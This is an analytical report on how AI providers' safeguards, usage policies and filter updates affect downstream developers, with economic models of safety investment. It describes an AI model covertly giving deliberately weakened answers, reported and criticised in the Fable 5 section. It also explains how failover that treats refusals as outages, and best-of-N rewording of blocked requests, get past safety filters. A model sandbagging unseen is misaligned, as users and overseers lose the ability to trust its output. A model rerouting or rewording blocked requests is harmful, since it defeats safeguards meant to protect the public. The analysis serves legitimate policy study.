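Failover to a backup provider replaces every safeguard that the first provider runs. The switch takes seconds and often happens while nobody is watching. A firm that relied on its first provider's filters might set up Gemini as a backup and never notice that Google's adjustable filters were off, because the assistant would seem to work normally.

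Account checks don't carry over either. If the first provider has blocked an abusive shopper by safety identifier, that block won't apply when the firm switches to the second provider during an outage, unless the firm keeps its own list.

Problems with a backup model are slow to appear because it seldom runs. If a firm gets 1,000 electrical questions a day and its main model is down for 13 hours in 90 days, the backup will answer about 540 questions. If it answers one question in 1,000 dangerously, it will more likely than not give no dangerous answers in that period. The main model, with the same error rate, would give about 90, and someone would presumably notice.

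The firm could continuously send 5% of its ordinary traffic to the backup. Over 90 days, the backup would answer about 4,500 questions, four or five of them dangerously. That gives the firm a fair chance of spotting the flaw, but real customers would receive the dangerous answers. To avoid that, the firm could send every question to both models and show only the main model's answer, but this costs more and lets a second company see everything the shoppers write.

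Failover can bypass safeguards if software treats the error from a blocked request as an outage and tries the next provider. A harmful request then gets an answer if any provider allows it. If three providers each let through 10% of harmful requests, independently of one another, the chain lets through 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Adding providers makes such a product less safe, especially when their safeguards differ widely.

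Developers can avoid this by switching models only when a service is down, not when it refuses a request. Anthropic does reroute refused Fable 5 requests, but to a less capable model of its own, so a person who triggers the classifier gets less help with an attack. A developer that routes refusals to an unfiltered open-weight model gives that person more help.

Sometimes the service that fails is a safeguard. The lamp-shop firm might use Claude for answers and OpenAI's free moderation service to screen shoppers' messages. If the moderation service goes down, the firm's software must either stop the assistant or keep it running without the check. Keeping it running makes the uptime figures look better, and a programmer in a hurry may choose it without seeing it as a safety decision.

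### Lost access and harm to people

Outage records show that many people lost access to AI services, but not that anyone got hurt. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classes the September outages as a harm because people couldn't use the services. The monitor's text is AI-generated and isn't the OECD's official view. Its definition of harm is broad enough to cover almost any outage, including one that only delays someone's essay.

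The little evidence from users suggests that most of them coped. When Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all had problems at once, the University of Iowa told staff and students that it had not observed direct effects on campus users. It advised them to try again shortly or use other tools for critical tasks. But this is one university's notice, written during the outage, so it is weak evidence of how the outage affected hospitals or people in distress who were relying on a chatbot.

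Harm of this kind would also be hard to see. If a clinic's assistant stopped passing on urgent messages for two hours, the clinic might record a late referral and never mention the model provider. If failover worked, a bad answer from the backup might cause the harm, and an outage tracker would show nothing.

Researchers could still look for harm from outages by treating them as natural experiments, because outages start suddenly, at times that providers publish, and for reasons unrelated to their users. Cheng, Lin and Zhao used this approach in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* and found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. The same comparison could work for calls to crisis lines, or for how long patients wait for a reply. A study of the 3 September outage would compare those hours with the same hours on other Thursdays, and sites that depended on Claude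 with sites that didn't. Detecting a rare injury would require data from several outages, since a single morning is too short.

The withdrawal of Mythos 5 may have been more harmful than either the September outages or the loss of Fable 5, because Mythos users were looking for security flaws to fix. They lost the model for two weeks. Any flaw they would have found in that time stayed open longer, and attackers who didn't need Mythos could keep looking. The number of such flaws, and whether anyone exploited them, isn't publicly known.

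## Who sets and changes the safety rules for downstream products

A developer can lose part of its product without an outage if its provider stops allowing what that part does. Providers state what they allow in a usage policy, which is part of the contract, and enforce it with filters, monitoring and account bans.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 model developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69, OpenAI 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only six. Twenty-six developers banned disinformation, but only eight restricted medical advice and seven banned weapons-related content. Sixteen barred customers from building competing services. The developers alone decided what was acceptable, and they rarely published anything about how they enforced their rules. Cloud companies that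 resold several developers' models would have had to enforce several different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that any of these companies did.

OpenAI used to check products before launch. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. It stopped registering applications that November, weeks before it released ChatGPT, and has relied on monitoring since. This made launching a product much easier, but developers may now learn how OpenAI interprets a rule only after they have customers.

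### Security testing, medical advice and military work

OpenAI published changes to its policy on 21 October 2026 and applied them from 20 November. It links to the previous version and lets anyone sign up for updates. Anthropic emails customers when its policy changes. The current version of its *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

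Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that its last rewrite simplified the language without adding new policies. The table relies on a summary, ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, for Google's rules on healthcare and exceptions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
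|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Bans malicious or abusive attacks; refuses vetted customers less often | Allows tests that the system's owner has authorised, but filters block some of them for customers it hasn't vetted | Bans help with phishing and malware |
| Medical advice | Bans tools that give tailored advice without "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | Requires a qualified person to review each recommendation before the patient gets it | Bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights, unless a human supervises them |
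| Military work | Bans weapons development and use; other national-security work needs approval | Bans weapons work and targeting, but may write different terms for governments | Had no explicit weapons clause in Klyman's 2024 count |
| Appeals and exceptions | Customers can appeal; OpenAI grants some partners exceptions | Security professionals whom it turns down can reapply after seven days | Google may make exceptions, for example for education or science |

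The companies differ most on medical advice. Suppose a developer sells a symptom checker that answers 2,000 people a day. Under Anthropic's rule, a clinician has to read every answer first. At two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours a day, so the developer needs more than eight full-time clinicians. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer could argue that a doctor who designed the questions and checks one answer in 20 is appropriately involved. The checking would take a little over three hours a day, but OpenAI decides whether it is enough. Google's rule covers decisions, so it may not apply to a product that only gives advice, though Google's separate developer terms can add limits.

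OpenAI has also changed whom its rule covers. An October 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". The current version bans building or offering tools that give other people such advice. This makes it clearer that the rule covers the developer of a symptom checker but not someone who asks ChatGPT about her own rash.

### A security product after a filter update

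Suppose a small company sells a tool, built on Claude, that tests its customers' websites for weaknesses. Customers type instructions and read the model's replies. When the tool finds a possible flaw, it tries a harmless attack to confirm it. After the provider updates its filters, the confirmation step starts to fail.

When a provider's safety rules block a request, the company using the model first sees an error message. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one that Helton received in April after asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. According to the message, the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and had triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content". It linked to an application form but didn't identify the words that had caused the block. Yet Anthropic's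 policy now states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

Providers have a reason to keep error messages vague, since naming the offending phrase would tell an attacker what to reword. The company's obvious way to find the cause is to send slightly different versions of the request until one gets through, but attackers do the same thing, so an honest developer debugging its product could look like an attacker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) calls the attack best-of-N jailbreaking and gives it as one reason for keeping logs. If each version has a 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 300 versions gets through is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

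Asking a reseller about these blocks may not help. According to Cursor's documentation, as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), they come directly from Anthropic's API, and Cursor sets none of the terms of Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals. OpenAI's customers can contact its support team about an unexpected block, giving the request's ID, the time and a short description of the task. But OpenAI says support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it.

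To get fewer blocks, the company has to prove its work is legitimate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has a tier for defensive work, one for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and one for testing critical systems such as power grids. For the penetration-testing tier, a small firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The firm must also run background checks and control its staff's devices. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that reviews are taking longer.

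Approval covers only the company's own systems. Serving customers needs a second approval, which depends on how they use the product.

| What customers can do | Can the company apply? |
|---|---|
| Receive finished work that the company's staff have reviewed | Yes; review takes about a week |
| Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Yes, but only for the defensive tier |
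| Prompt the model | Not yet |

The company's product falls in the last row, so no amount of evidence will get it approved. The company could remove the chat window and offer only defensive features, or have its own staff run the tests. Suppose it has 300 customers who each pay $40 a month and need one hour of a tester's time a month, at $50 an hour. It would earn $12,000 a month and spend $15,000 on testers.

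Moving to OpenAI wouldn't solve this. OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, is also closed to customer-facing products. OpenAI refers such products to a partner programme, but applying guarantees neither access nor a timeline. OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian application form with terms in English, gives OpenAI sole discretion to suspend a customer without a refund. If a customer breaks the programme's terms and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer has to pay, without the usual cap on its liability.

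Even an approved customer can lose access through no fault of its own. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak because of a technical error in its verification process, for which it apologised. It told them to reapply but didn't promise to restore their access. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that everything had worked until the day before, but that OpenAI's site now showed a message that the user's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible.

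Filter updates can also help developers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the new model could search for software flaws. Anthropic expected the model's cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often than Fable 5's in an average Claude Code session. Penetration testing requests still go to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic also said in the announcement that Claude Security, its own product for finding flaws in code, now ran on Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic can supervise its own product more closely than another developer's, which is a fair safety reason to treat them differently. But it also benefits commercially when a competing product has to wait for its permission.

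### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic attached two new conditions to Fable 5 when it released the model on 9 June 2026. The first affected business customers whose agreements had barred Anthropic from keeping their prompts or answers. To use Fable 5, they had to accept 30 days' storage, or longer for anything Anthropic's systems flagged. Anthropic stated this openly and didn't change the terms for its older models. But a law firm that had promised its clients not to let outsiders store their documents couldn't easily accept the condition. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

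The second condition limited help with building advanced language models. Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as how to build the systems that train large models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included altering the prompt and using steering vectors to adjust the model's internal activity. Users wouldn't see when this happened, although Anthropic did tell them when its biology or cybersecurity filters rerouted a request.

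The complaint that Anthropic imposed these limits without notice is partly right. The system card disclosed the policy, but nobody could tell when it had weakened a particular answer.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. They could affect trust much more widely, because a researcher who got a poor answer about training code couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or the limits had weakened its answer. Anyone testing the model's ability to do AI research, which is partly a safety question, might also have underestimated it.

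Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's.

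Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. It kept the limits themselves, which Willison (2026) would have preferred it to drop.

The retention rule took 12 weeks to change. On 1 September, Anthropic announced the system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 without retention until the system was ready. Anthropic says it had by then consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Some smaller companies, such as Cognition, also took part.

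### The conflict with the Defense Department

Anthropic's policy banned using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department wanted those restrictions removed, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Grogan cites two laws as the basis for the designation, one on the department's own supply chain and the other on information technology across the federal government. The government also excluded Anthropic from its contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court on 9 March, the day Grogan's account ends.

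The designation could also hurt companies that had no part in the dispute. Suppose a contractor sells the department a payroll assistant that runs on Claude. The assistant has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, but the contractor may still have to replace the model to keep the department as a customer. ConductAtlas lists federal and defence contractors among those affected.

Grogan sees the designation as part of a normal pattern in which governments take control of strategic technology. A government that relies on a company's API also relies on that company's policies and finances, whereas nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the government holds itself. There is also a democratic argument for government control, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management.

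These are good reasons for a government to buy from someone else or run its own model, but weaker reasons for penalising a supplier that won't sell on the government's terms, because that also puts pressure on the supplier's other customers. OpenAI, which accepts national-security work, has somewhat similar limits. Its policy refers to a ban on mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgement over the use of force. Companies with similar limits can still disagree with the government about who decides whether a particular operation breaks them.

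In June the same government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. Within the previous four months, it had penalised the company for rules it considered too strict. Both decisions affected developers who had no say in them.

The government also has less visible ways to influence who can use a model. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest cybersecurity tier "in collaboration with the US government". That tier covers tests of the systems that banks use to send one another money. American officials might therefore help decide whether a British bank can use Claude for such a test.

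### Should providers write the rules?

Providers have good reasons to set their own terms. If someone uses a product built on Claude to plan a poisoning, newspapers will name Anthropic, and the victim's family may sue it. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about what Claude can do, and it can block a new kind of attack in hours, while a legislature may need years. Developers who dislike the terms can choose not to accept them.

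Providers pass on some of their liability, which weakens the argument from liability. Klyman argues that usage policies shift responsibility from the company that built a model to people who may be poorly placed to bear it. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires users to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model. Providers can't pass on damage to their reputation so easily, so reputation probably gives them a stronger reason than liability to care about how people use their models.

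The argument from consent works for developers but hardly at all for the people who use their products. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of any product that includes Claude. When Claude helps produce medical advice, the patient must be told that AI was involved, but the developer doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. The patient could therefore be subject to rules without knowing which company wrote them, let alone having any influence over them.

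Someone has to be able to refuse a request for help with a biological weapon, and for now providers are in the best position to do it. Their case for setting a rule is weakest when the rule also protects their business, as limits on building rival models do. Outsiders should be able to examine the reasons for providers' rules, especially rules of this kind.

Better procedures would answer some of the objections while leaving providers in charge of the rules. OpenAI gave developers 30 days to prepare for its new policy, but a filter update can disrupt a product just as badly without any change in policy. Anthropic's list of changes it announces by email includes policies and terms but doesn't mention filters. Providers could warn established customers about filter changes that are likely to affect them, except when an urgent attack makes that unsafe. They could also let someone outside the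 company hear appeals, which OpenAI currently reviews itself.

### Do three rulebooks give developers a choice?

Klyman measured the similarity of two developers' policies as the share of the 127 categories on which they made the same choice. Anthropic scored below 0.6 with each of the other developers whose models Amazon sold, so it differed from each on more than 50 categories. That probably exaggerates the practical difference, because Klyman counted a restriction only if the wording was nearly identical, and all 30 developers banned illegal content in general terms. If one policy named malware and another banned only illegal activity in general, Klyman counted them as different even though both ruled out ransomware.

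Today's policies differ enough to give some developers a choice. A tool that writes campaign speeches would break OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, while Anthropic bans deceptive political content but not campaigning as such. Anthropic bans erotic chats, but OpenAI has no general ban on them for adults. The developer of the symptom checker would also have good reason to compare terms.

Developers have less choice when they build security products or train rival models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar restrictions on both. The two companies' data retention policies have also become more alike. Anthropic introduced customer-controlled storage a month after OpenAI introduced a similar policy, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*.

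Rules against dangerous uses work partly because there are few providers, so a refused user can't simply go to a more lenient one. This reasoning is less convincing for rules against training rival models, though both companies argue that a model trained on another model's answers can gain that model's abilities without its safeguards.

Providers' rules can also affect how easily developers switch. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required services that give other companies direct access to its models to get its approval first. Anthropic also bans unauthorised reselling. A service like OpenRouter, which helps developers switch between providers, therefore needs those providers' permission.

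## When downstream developers demand safeguards and when they avoid them

A developer that dislikes its provider's safeguards can ask for different ones, accept them or leave the provider. Its choice depends mostly on how much revenue safety brings in, how much it costs and how much of the safety work the provider will do anyway. Two economic models of these incentives give different answers on whether a weak safety rule can make AI products less safe.

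### One provider and one developer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider that brings an AI system to safety level *b*₀ and a developer that then raises it to *b*₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*. The provider gets a share *s* of that revenue and the developer gets the rest. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds:

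provider's payoff = *s* *r* *b*₁ − *c*₀*b*₀²

developer's payoff = (1 − *s*) *r* *b*₁ − *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

The solution starts with the developer's decision because the developer moves last. At the margin, safety earns the developer (1 − *s*)*r* per unit and costs it 2*c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀) per unit. The developer stops when the two are equal, so it adds (1 − *s*)*r*/(2*c*₁) to the level of safety it received from the provider. The provider knows this and stops at *b*₀ = *sr*/(2*c*₀).

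Suppose *r* is 1, the companies agree in advance on an equal split, and both cost coefficients are 1/2. Each company then adds 0.5, so the finished product has a safety level of 1.0. Each earns 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.375.

Now a regulator requires the developer's product, which is already at a safety level of 1.0, to reach at least 0.9. This requirement lowers safety to 0.9 because the provider stops investing. If the provider does nothing, the developer has to get from 0 to 0.9 alone. That costs the developer 0.405 and leaves it with a profit of 0.045, which is still better than closing down. The provider therefore collects 0.45 without spending anything.

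Without the rule, doing nothing would have been a mistake, because the developer would still have added only 0.5 and the provider would have earned 0.25.

In this example, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 that applies only to the developer backfires. If the provider received only a fifth of the revenue, the floor would have to be above 0.9 to backfire, because the provider would have less to gain by holding back. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this model, some weak floor backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

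| Minimum safety required | Provider's level | Finished product | Provider's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 from the developer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 2.25 from the developer | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.844 | 0 |
| 0.55 from the provider | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.374 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 from the provider, 1.1 from the developer | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
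| 1 from the provider, 2 from the developer | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Strict rules on the developer raise safety. The developer would lose money meeting a safety floor of 2.25 by itself, so the provider contributes just enough to safety to keep it in business. Of all the floors that apply only to the developer, this one earns the provider the most profit and leaves the developer with none.

Each company can therefore gain from a rule that binds the other. Providers write such rules for their customers. Anthropic's requirement that a clinician review medical advice, for example, in effect sets a minimum safety standard for developers. In this model, even a provider that cared only about money would want its customers to meet a strict standard, as long as safer products sold better.

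Moderate safety floors on both companies raise both companies' profits, but the companies can't get the same result just by promising each other to do more. Suppose each promises to add 1 unit of safety. Once the provider has added its unit, the developer can add only half a unit and earn 0.625 instead of 0.5, which leaves the provider with 0.25. The provider expects this, so it never adds the full unit. A regulator that enforces both promises solves the problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation. A contract could also work if each company could check the other's work, but a developer can hardly audit a provider's training.

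Laufer and colleagues found similar results when they solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the companies also invest in performance. Rules backfired when they fell mainly on the developer and were slightly weaker than what the companies would have done anyway. The rules that helped both companies required roughly equal work from each. In a separate set of examples, where only the developer faced a safety rule, the provider put all its effort into performance and left safety to the developer.

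### Several developers in competition

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that serves competing developers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first invests in safety, then bargains with each developer over fees. The developers then make their own safety investments and compete for customers. Accidents cost the developers money through lost reputation or penalties, and more safety training makes accidents rarer.

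Each developer has a target for total safety and adds whatever the provider doesn't supply. If the target is 100 and the provider supplies 60, each developer adds 40. If the provider supplies 80, each adds 20, and the product is no safer than before. Total safety rises only when the provider supplies more than 100, and by then the developers have stopped investing. The developers are free-riding on the provider, but this doesn't make their customers less safe.

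Competition makes developers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from its rivals. The agency gains from winning those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because the rivals lose them.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. If the developers' products are moderately close substitutes and doubling the safety data halves accident costs, each of two developers aims for about 15% more safety than would suit the industry. With ten developers, each aims for twice as much as would suit the industry. But each of the ten aims for about a third less safety than each of the two, because it has a smaller business to protect, so these results don't show that competition increases safety.

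The provider may invest too little because it negotiates fees after it has spent the money. For example, it could spend $6 million on training that would save its customers $10 million. If it can recover only half of the savings through higher fees, it would lose $1 million, so it won't do the training, even though the industry would gain $4 million overall. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token, since token fees discourage use.

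In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety has no effect if developers already aim higher. If they are aiming for a safety level of 100, a minimum of 90 changes nothing. A minimum of 120 raises safety and never reduces the provider's investment, though a very strict rule could make developers stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and not modeling competition or fee bargaining directly. Competition seems to matter least, because even a single developer with Tsoy's costs would fill any gap below its target.

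The costs determine how the developer responds when the provider does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated developer adds the same 0.5 however much the provider does, so the provider has to keep investing or the product gets worse and earns less. A regulatory floor removes that pressure because the developer must fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, the developer fills the gap even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

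The timing of the bargain matters too. In the worked example, when the provider does nothing, the developer's costs rise from 0.125 to 0.405, but the provider still gets half the revenue because the two firms fixed the split beforehand. If they negotiated a lump-sum fee afterwards, the developer could refuse to pay as much for a less safe model. Either change would stop the rule from backfiring.

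Laufer and colleagues' model probably fits small developers better. The lamp-shop firm pays the provider's listed price and can't renegotiate it when a filter gets worse. A large bank can bargain, and its staff can make up for some missing safeguards. But neither can replace the provider's monitoring across many accounts. Both models also assume that the developer knows exactly how safe the provider's AI model is. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier shows how unrealistic that assumption can be.

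Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers common errors that become rarer as companies collect more safety data, so it doesn't show that weak rules are harmless against a rare attack that a company may never see in its data and whose damage it couldn't afford to pay for.

### When a safeguard costs sales

In both models, safety is profitable. Many safeguards are, since a shop won't keep an assistant that insults its customers. But a safeguard can also block people who are willing to pay, as Fable 5's new classifier did when it stopped harmless coding requests.

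In the worked example, suppose each unit of safety still earns 1 but also blocks 0.6 of other sales. The net revenue per unit is then 0.4, so each company adds only 0.2, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.4. If a unit of safety blocks more than 1 of other sales, neither company adds any. The developer would then like to remove some of the safety the provider supplied. Laufer and colleagues' model doesn't allow this, but a real developer may be able to do it by choosing another supplier. Tsoy's model doesn't capture the problem either, because it assumes that extra safety investment never makes the AI model less useful.

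The incentive is even weaker when outsiders bear the harm. Suppose that sending electrical questions to a human costs the lamp-shop firm $12,000 a year in staff time and prevents an average of $50,000 a year in fire damage. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would keep the safeguard. If it expected to pay a tenth, dropping the safeguard would save it $12,000 and cost it only $5,000. The safeguard saves the firm money only if it expects to pay more than 24% of the damage.

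Even full legal liability may not give a firm enough reason to prevent a very large harm. A firm with $2 million can't pay for $100 million of damage, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $98 million.

In an extension that counts harm to consumers, Tsoy finds that counting this harm can lower the best level of safety investment, because safer products sell more, and more sales lead to more of the accidents that training can't prevent. This is possible if those accidents cause most of the harm. Restricting the product would then make more sense than subsidising its training.

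### Which developers should want what

Who bears the harm and how easily a developer can switch suppliers give a rough prediction of what it will do.

| | Switching is hard | Switching is easy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer bears most of the harm | Demands better safeguards and adds its own | Moves to a safer provider, or threatens to |
| Others bear most of the harm | Free-rides on the provider's safeguards and asks for fewer blocks | Leaves for a cheaper or less restrictive supplier |

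A bank that would have to refund customers after a bad payment belongs in the top row. A service that writes bulk marketing messages, some of them misleading, belongs in the bottom row and can probably switch models in an afternoon. The lamp-shop firm is somewhere on the left. It would lose shops after a fire, but most of the damage would fall on other people.

Developers in the top row may also free-ride. A better filter might be worth $2,000 a year to each of 100 small firms, or $200,000 a year in total. But if documenting the problem and persuading the provider takes $10,000 of staff time, no single firm will do it. A customer that would gain $50,000 might, and the small firms would then benefit from its work. Pressure on providers is therefore likely to come from a few large customers and reflect what those customers want.

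Downstream developers won't always press providers for more monitoring. The large companies that objected to Anthropic storing their prompts wanted to protect their own data, but the storage was a safeguard against misuse. When a bank demands safety from its provider, it can be sincere but mainly concerned with protecting itself.

Easy switching may do less for safety than the table suggests. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers, competition lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. But the sketch assumes that developers choose a provider before the provider invests in safety, so a provider can't attract them by being safer. In practice it could, if developers could compare providers' safeguards. They can more easily compare prices and how often filters interfere, which gives providers a reason to compete on those instead.

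### What app developers did when Apple restricted tracking

The closest measured parallel is a privacy rule. On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same person in different apps. The rule protects users at many developers' expense. It applied to the whole App Store at once, so its effects are easier to study than those of Apple's launches of competing products, which Leyden found varied widely between markets.

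*Opt-In to Innovation?* (Nowak, Janssen and Figge, 2025) cites research on American iPhone users in which the share of ad views that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18% in about a year. Trackable views sold for 51% more than others, so developers' advertising revenue fell by about a fifth.

Few developers left Apple's store after it introduced App Tracking Transparency. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared apps in Apple's and Google's stores over 18 months. New apps on Apple's store fell by about 16% relative to Google's, but mostly because of a sharp drop that ended within weeks. Developers used slightly fewer advertising tools and slightly more payment and login tools. Entry and exit changed less among apps available in both stores than among apps available in only one, presumably because Android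 income cushioned the loss, so having an alternative doesn't always make a developer leave.

Cheyre and colleagues call the effect on updates trivial, which may be too reassuring. The share of apps updated in a given month fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 6.8%, a drop of about a tenth. They consider an effect trivial if it is small compared with the normal variation between observations. Updates are rare and vary a lot, so even a drop of three-quarters would have counted as trivial by that standard.

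Developers who depended on advertising may have worked harder than others. Nowak and colleagues used a language model to pick out updates that added features or content. After Apple announced the rule in June 2020, such updates became rarer among iPhone apps in general, but the drop was smaller among apps with advertising tools. Cheyre and colleagues compared Apple with Google and measured every kind of update, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

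Google's outright ban on targeted advertising in children's Android games in 2019 had a different effect, according to a study by Kircher and Foerderer that Nowak and colleagues cite. Feature updates fell, especially among young developers who depended on advertising and had few other products. Developers did more work only on high-quality games in high demand. A safeguard that leaves developers some way to earn money may therefore be less likely to make them neglect their products, though the comparison is loose because the two studies cover different apps.

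Some developers gained from Apple's rule. Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu (2026) studied the 5,000 most popular games on iPhones and Android in the United States in *Is data privacy a losing game?*. The rule raised iPhone games' revenue because developers redesigned what they sold inside the games and released more major updates. It also reduced entry into the market and made it more concentrated. A safeguard may therefore keep out newcomers if only established developers have the resources to adapt to it.

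### Did the tracking stop?

Apple's rule worked best where Apple controlled the technology. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. Of the older versions, 26% sent the advertising identifier over the internet, while none of the newer ones did on a phone set to refuse tracking.

But the average number of tracking libraries, outside code that collects data on users, barely fell, from 3.7 per app to 3.6. The apps also contacted slightly more tracking companies' addresses when they first opened. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps in which an outside company was still producing a shared identifier on its own servers, against Apple's policy. They reported this to Apple in November 2021, and it was still happening in some of the apps the following February. The presence of a tracking library doesn't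 prove that an app tracks people, so the nine cases are better evidence of evasion than the averages.

Few developers responded to Apple's tracking rule by charging users directly, the alternative that privacy advocates might have preferred. Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* compares more than 580,000 Apple apps with apps on Google's store and finds only a small short-run shift towards payments, which was larger among apps that relied on Apple and on tracking. According to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds*, the study's July 2026 revision found that the rule increased the share of apps with an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points.

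According to PPC Land, Kesler found the clearest adaptation in the data that apps collect. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data linked to an identified user rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. These figures may exaggerate the change, because most apps in 2021 didn't yet have the label on which Apple makes developers disclose the data they collect, while 85% had it by 2025. If 40% had a label in 2021, the share among labelled apps rose only from 26% to 28%. Newer apps do disclose more linked data than older ones, but they may be different kinds of apps.

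The labels depend on developers' honesty, and many developers weren't honest or didn't know what their own apps did. *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2025) checked 852 apps available in both stores against records from a large company that buys mobile advertising. About 40% shared the device's advertising identifier despite saying they didn't. This earned them about 10% more advertising revenue on Apple's phones and 70% more on Google's.

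Penalties have to be large to deter developers from breaking rules for those gains. If a developer gains 10% of its yearly advertising revenue by breaking a rule and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed two years' advertising revenue to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. For a gain of 70%, it has to exceed 14 years' revenue.

Popular and highly rated apps were no more likely to comply than others, which is evidence against the idea that developers will behave well to protect their reputations. Older and larger apps complied more. Most of the sample was games with a lot of advertising, so it doesn't represent all developers.

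AI providers have the same two kinds of safeguards. A filter on the provider's own servers is like the advertising identifier, because developers can't use the model without going through it, while a usage policy that requires human review is like the privacy label. Apple's experience suggests that developers will comply with the filter more reliably than the policy, at least until they change suppliers.

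AI differs most from app stores in how easily developers can change suppliers. App developers who left Apple's store lost their iPhone customers, so most stayed and adapted. A firm that moves its assistant from Claude to an open-weight model can keep all its customers, who may not notice the change. AI developers who dislike a safeguard are therefore more likely to leave their provider than app developers were to leave Apple's store.

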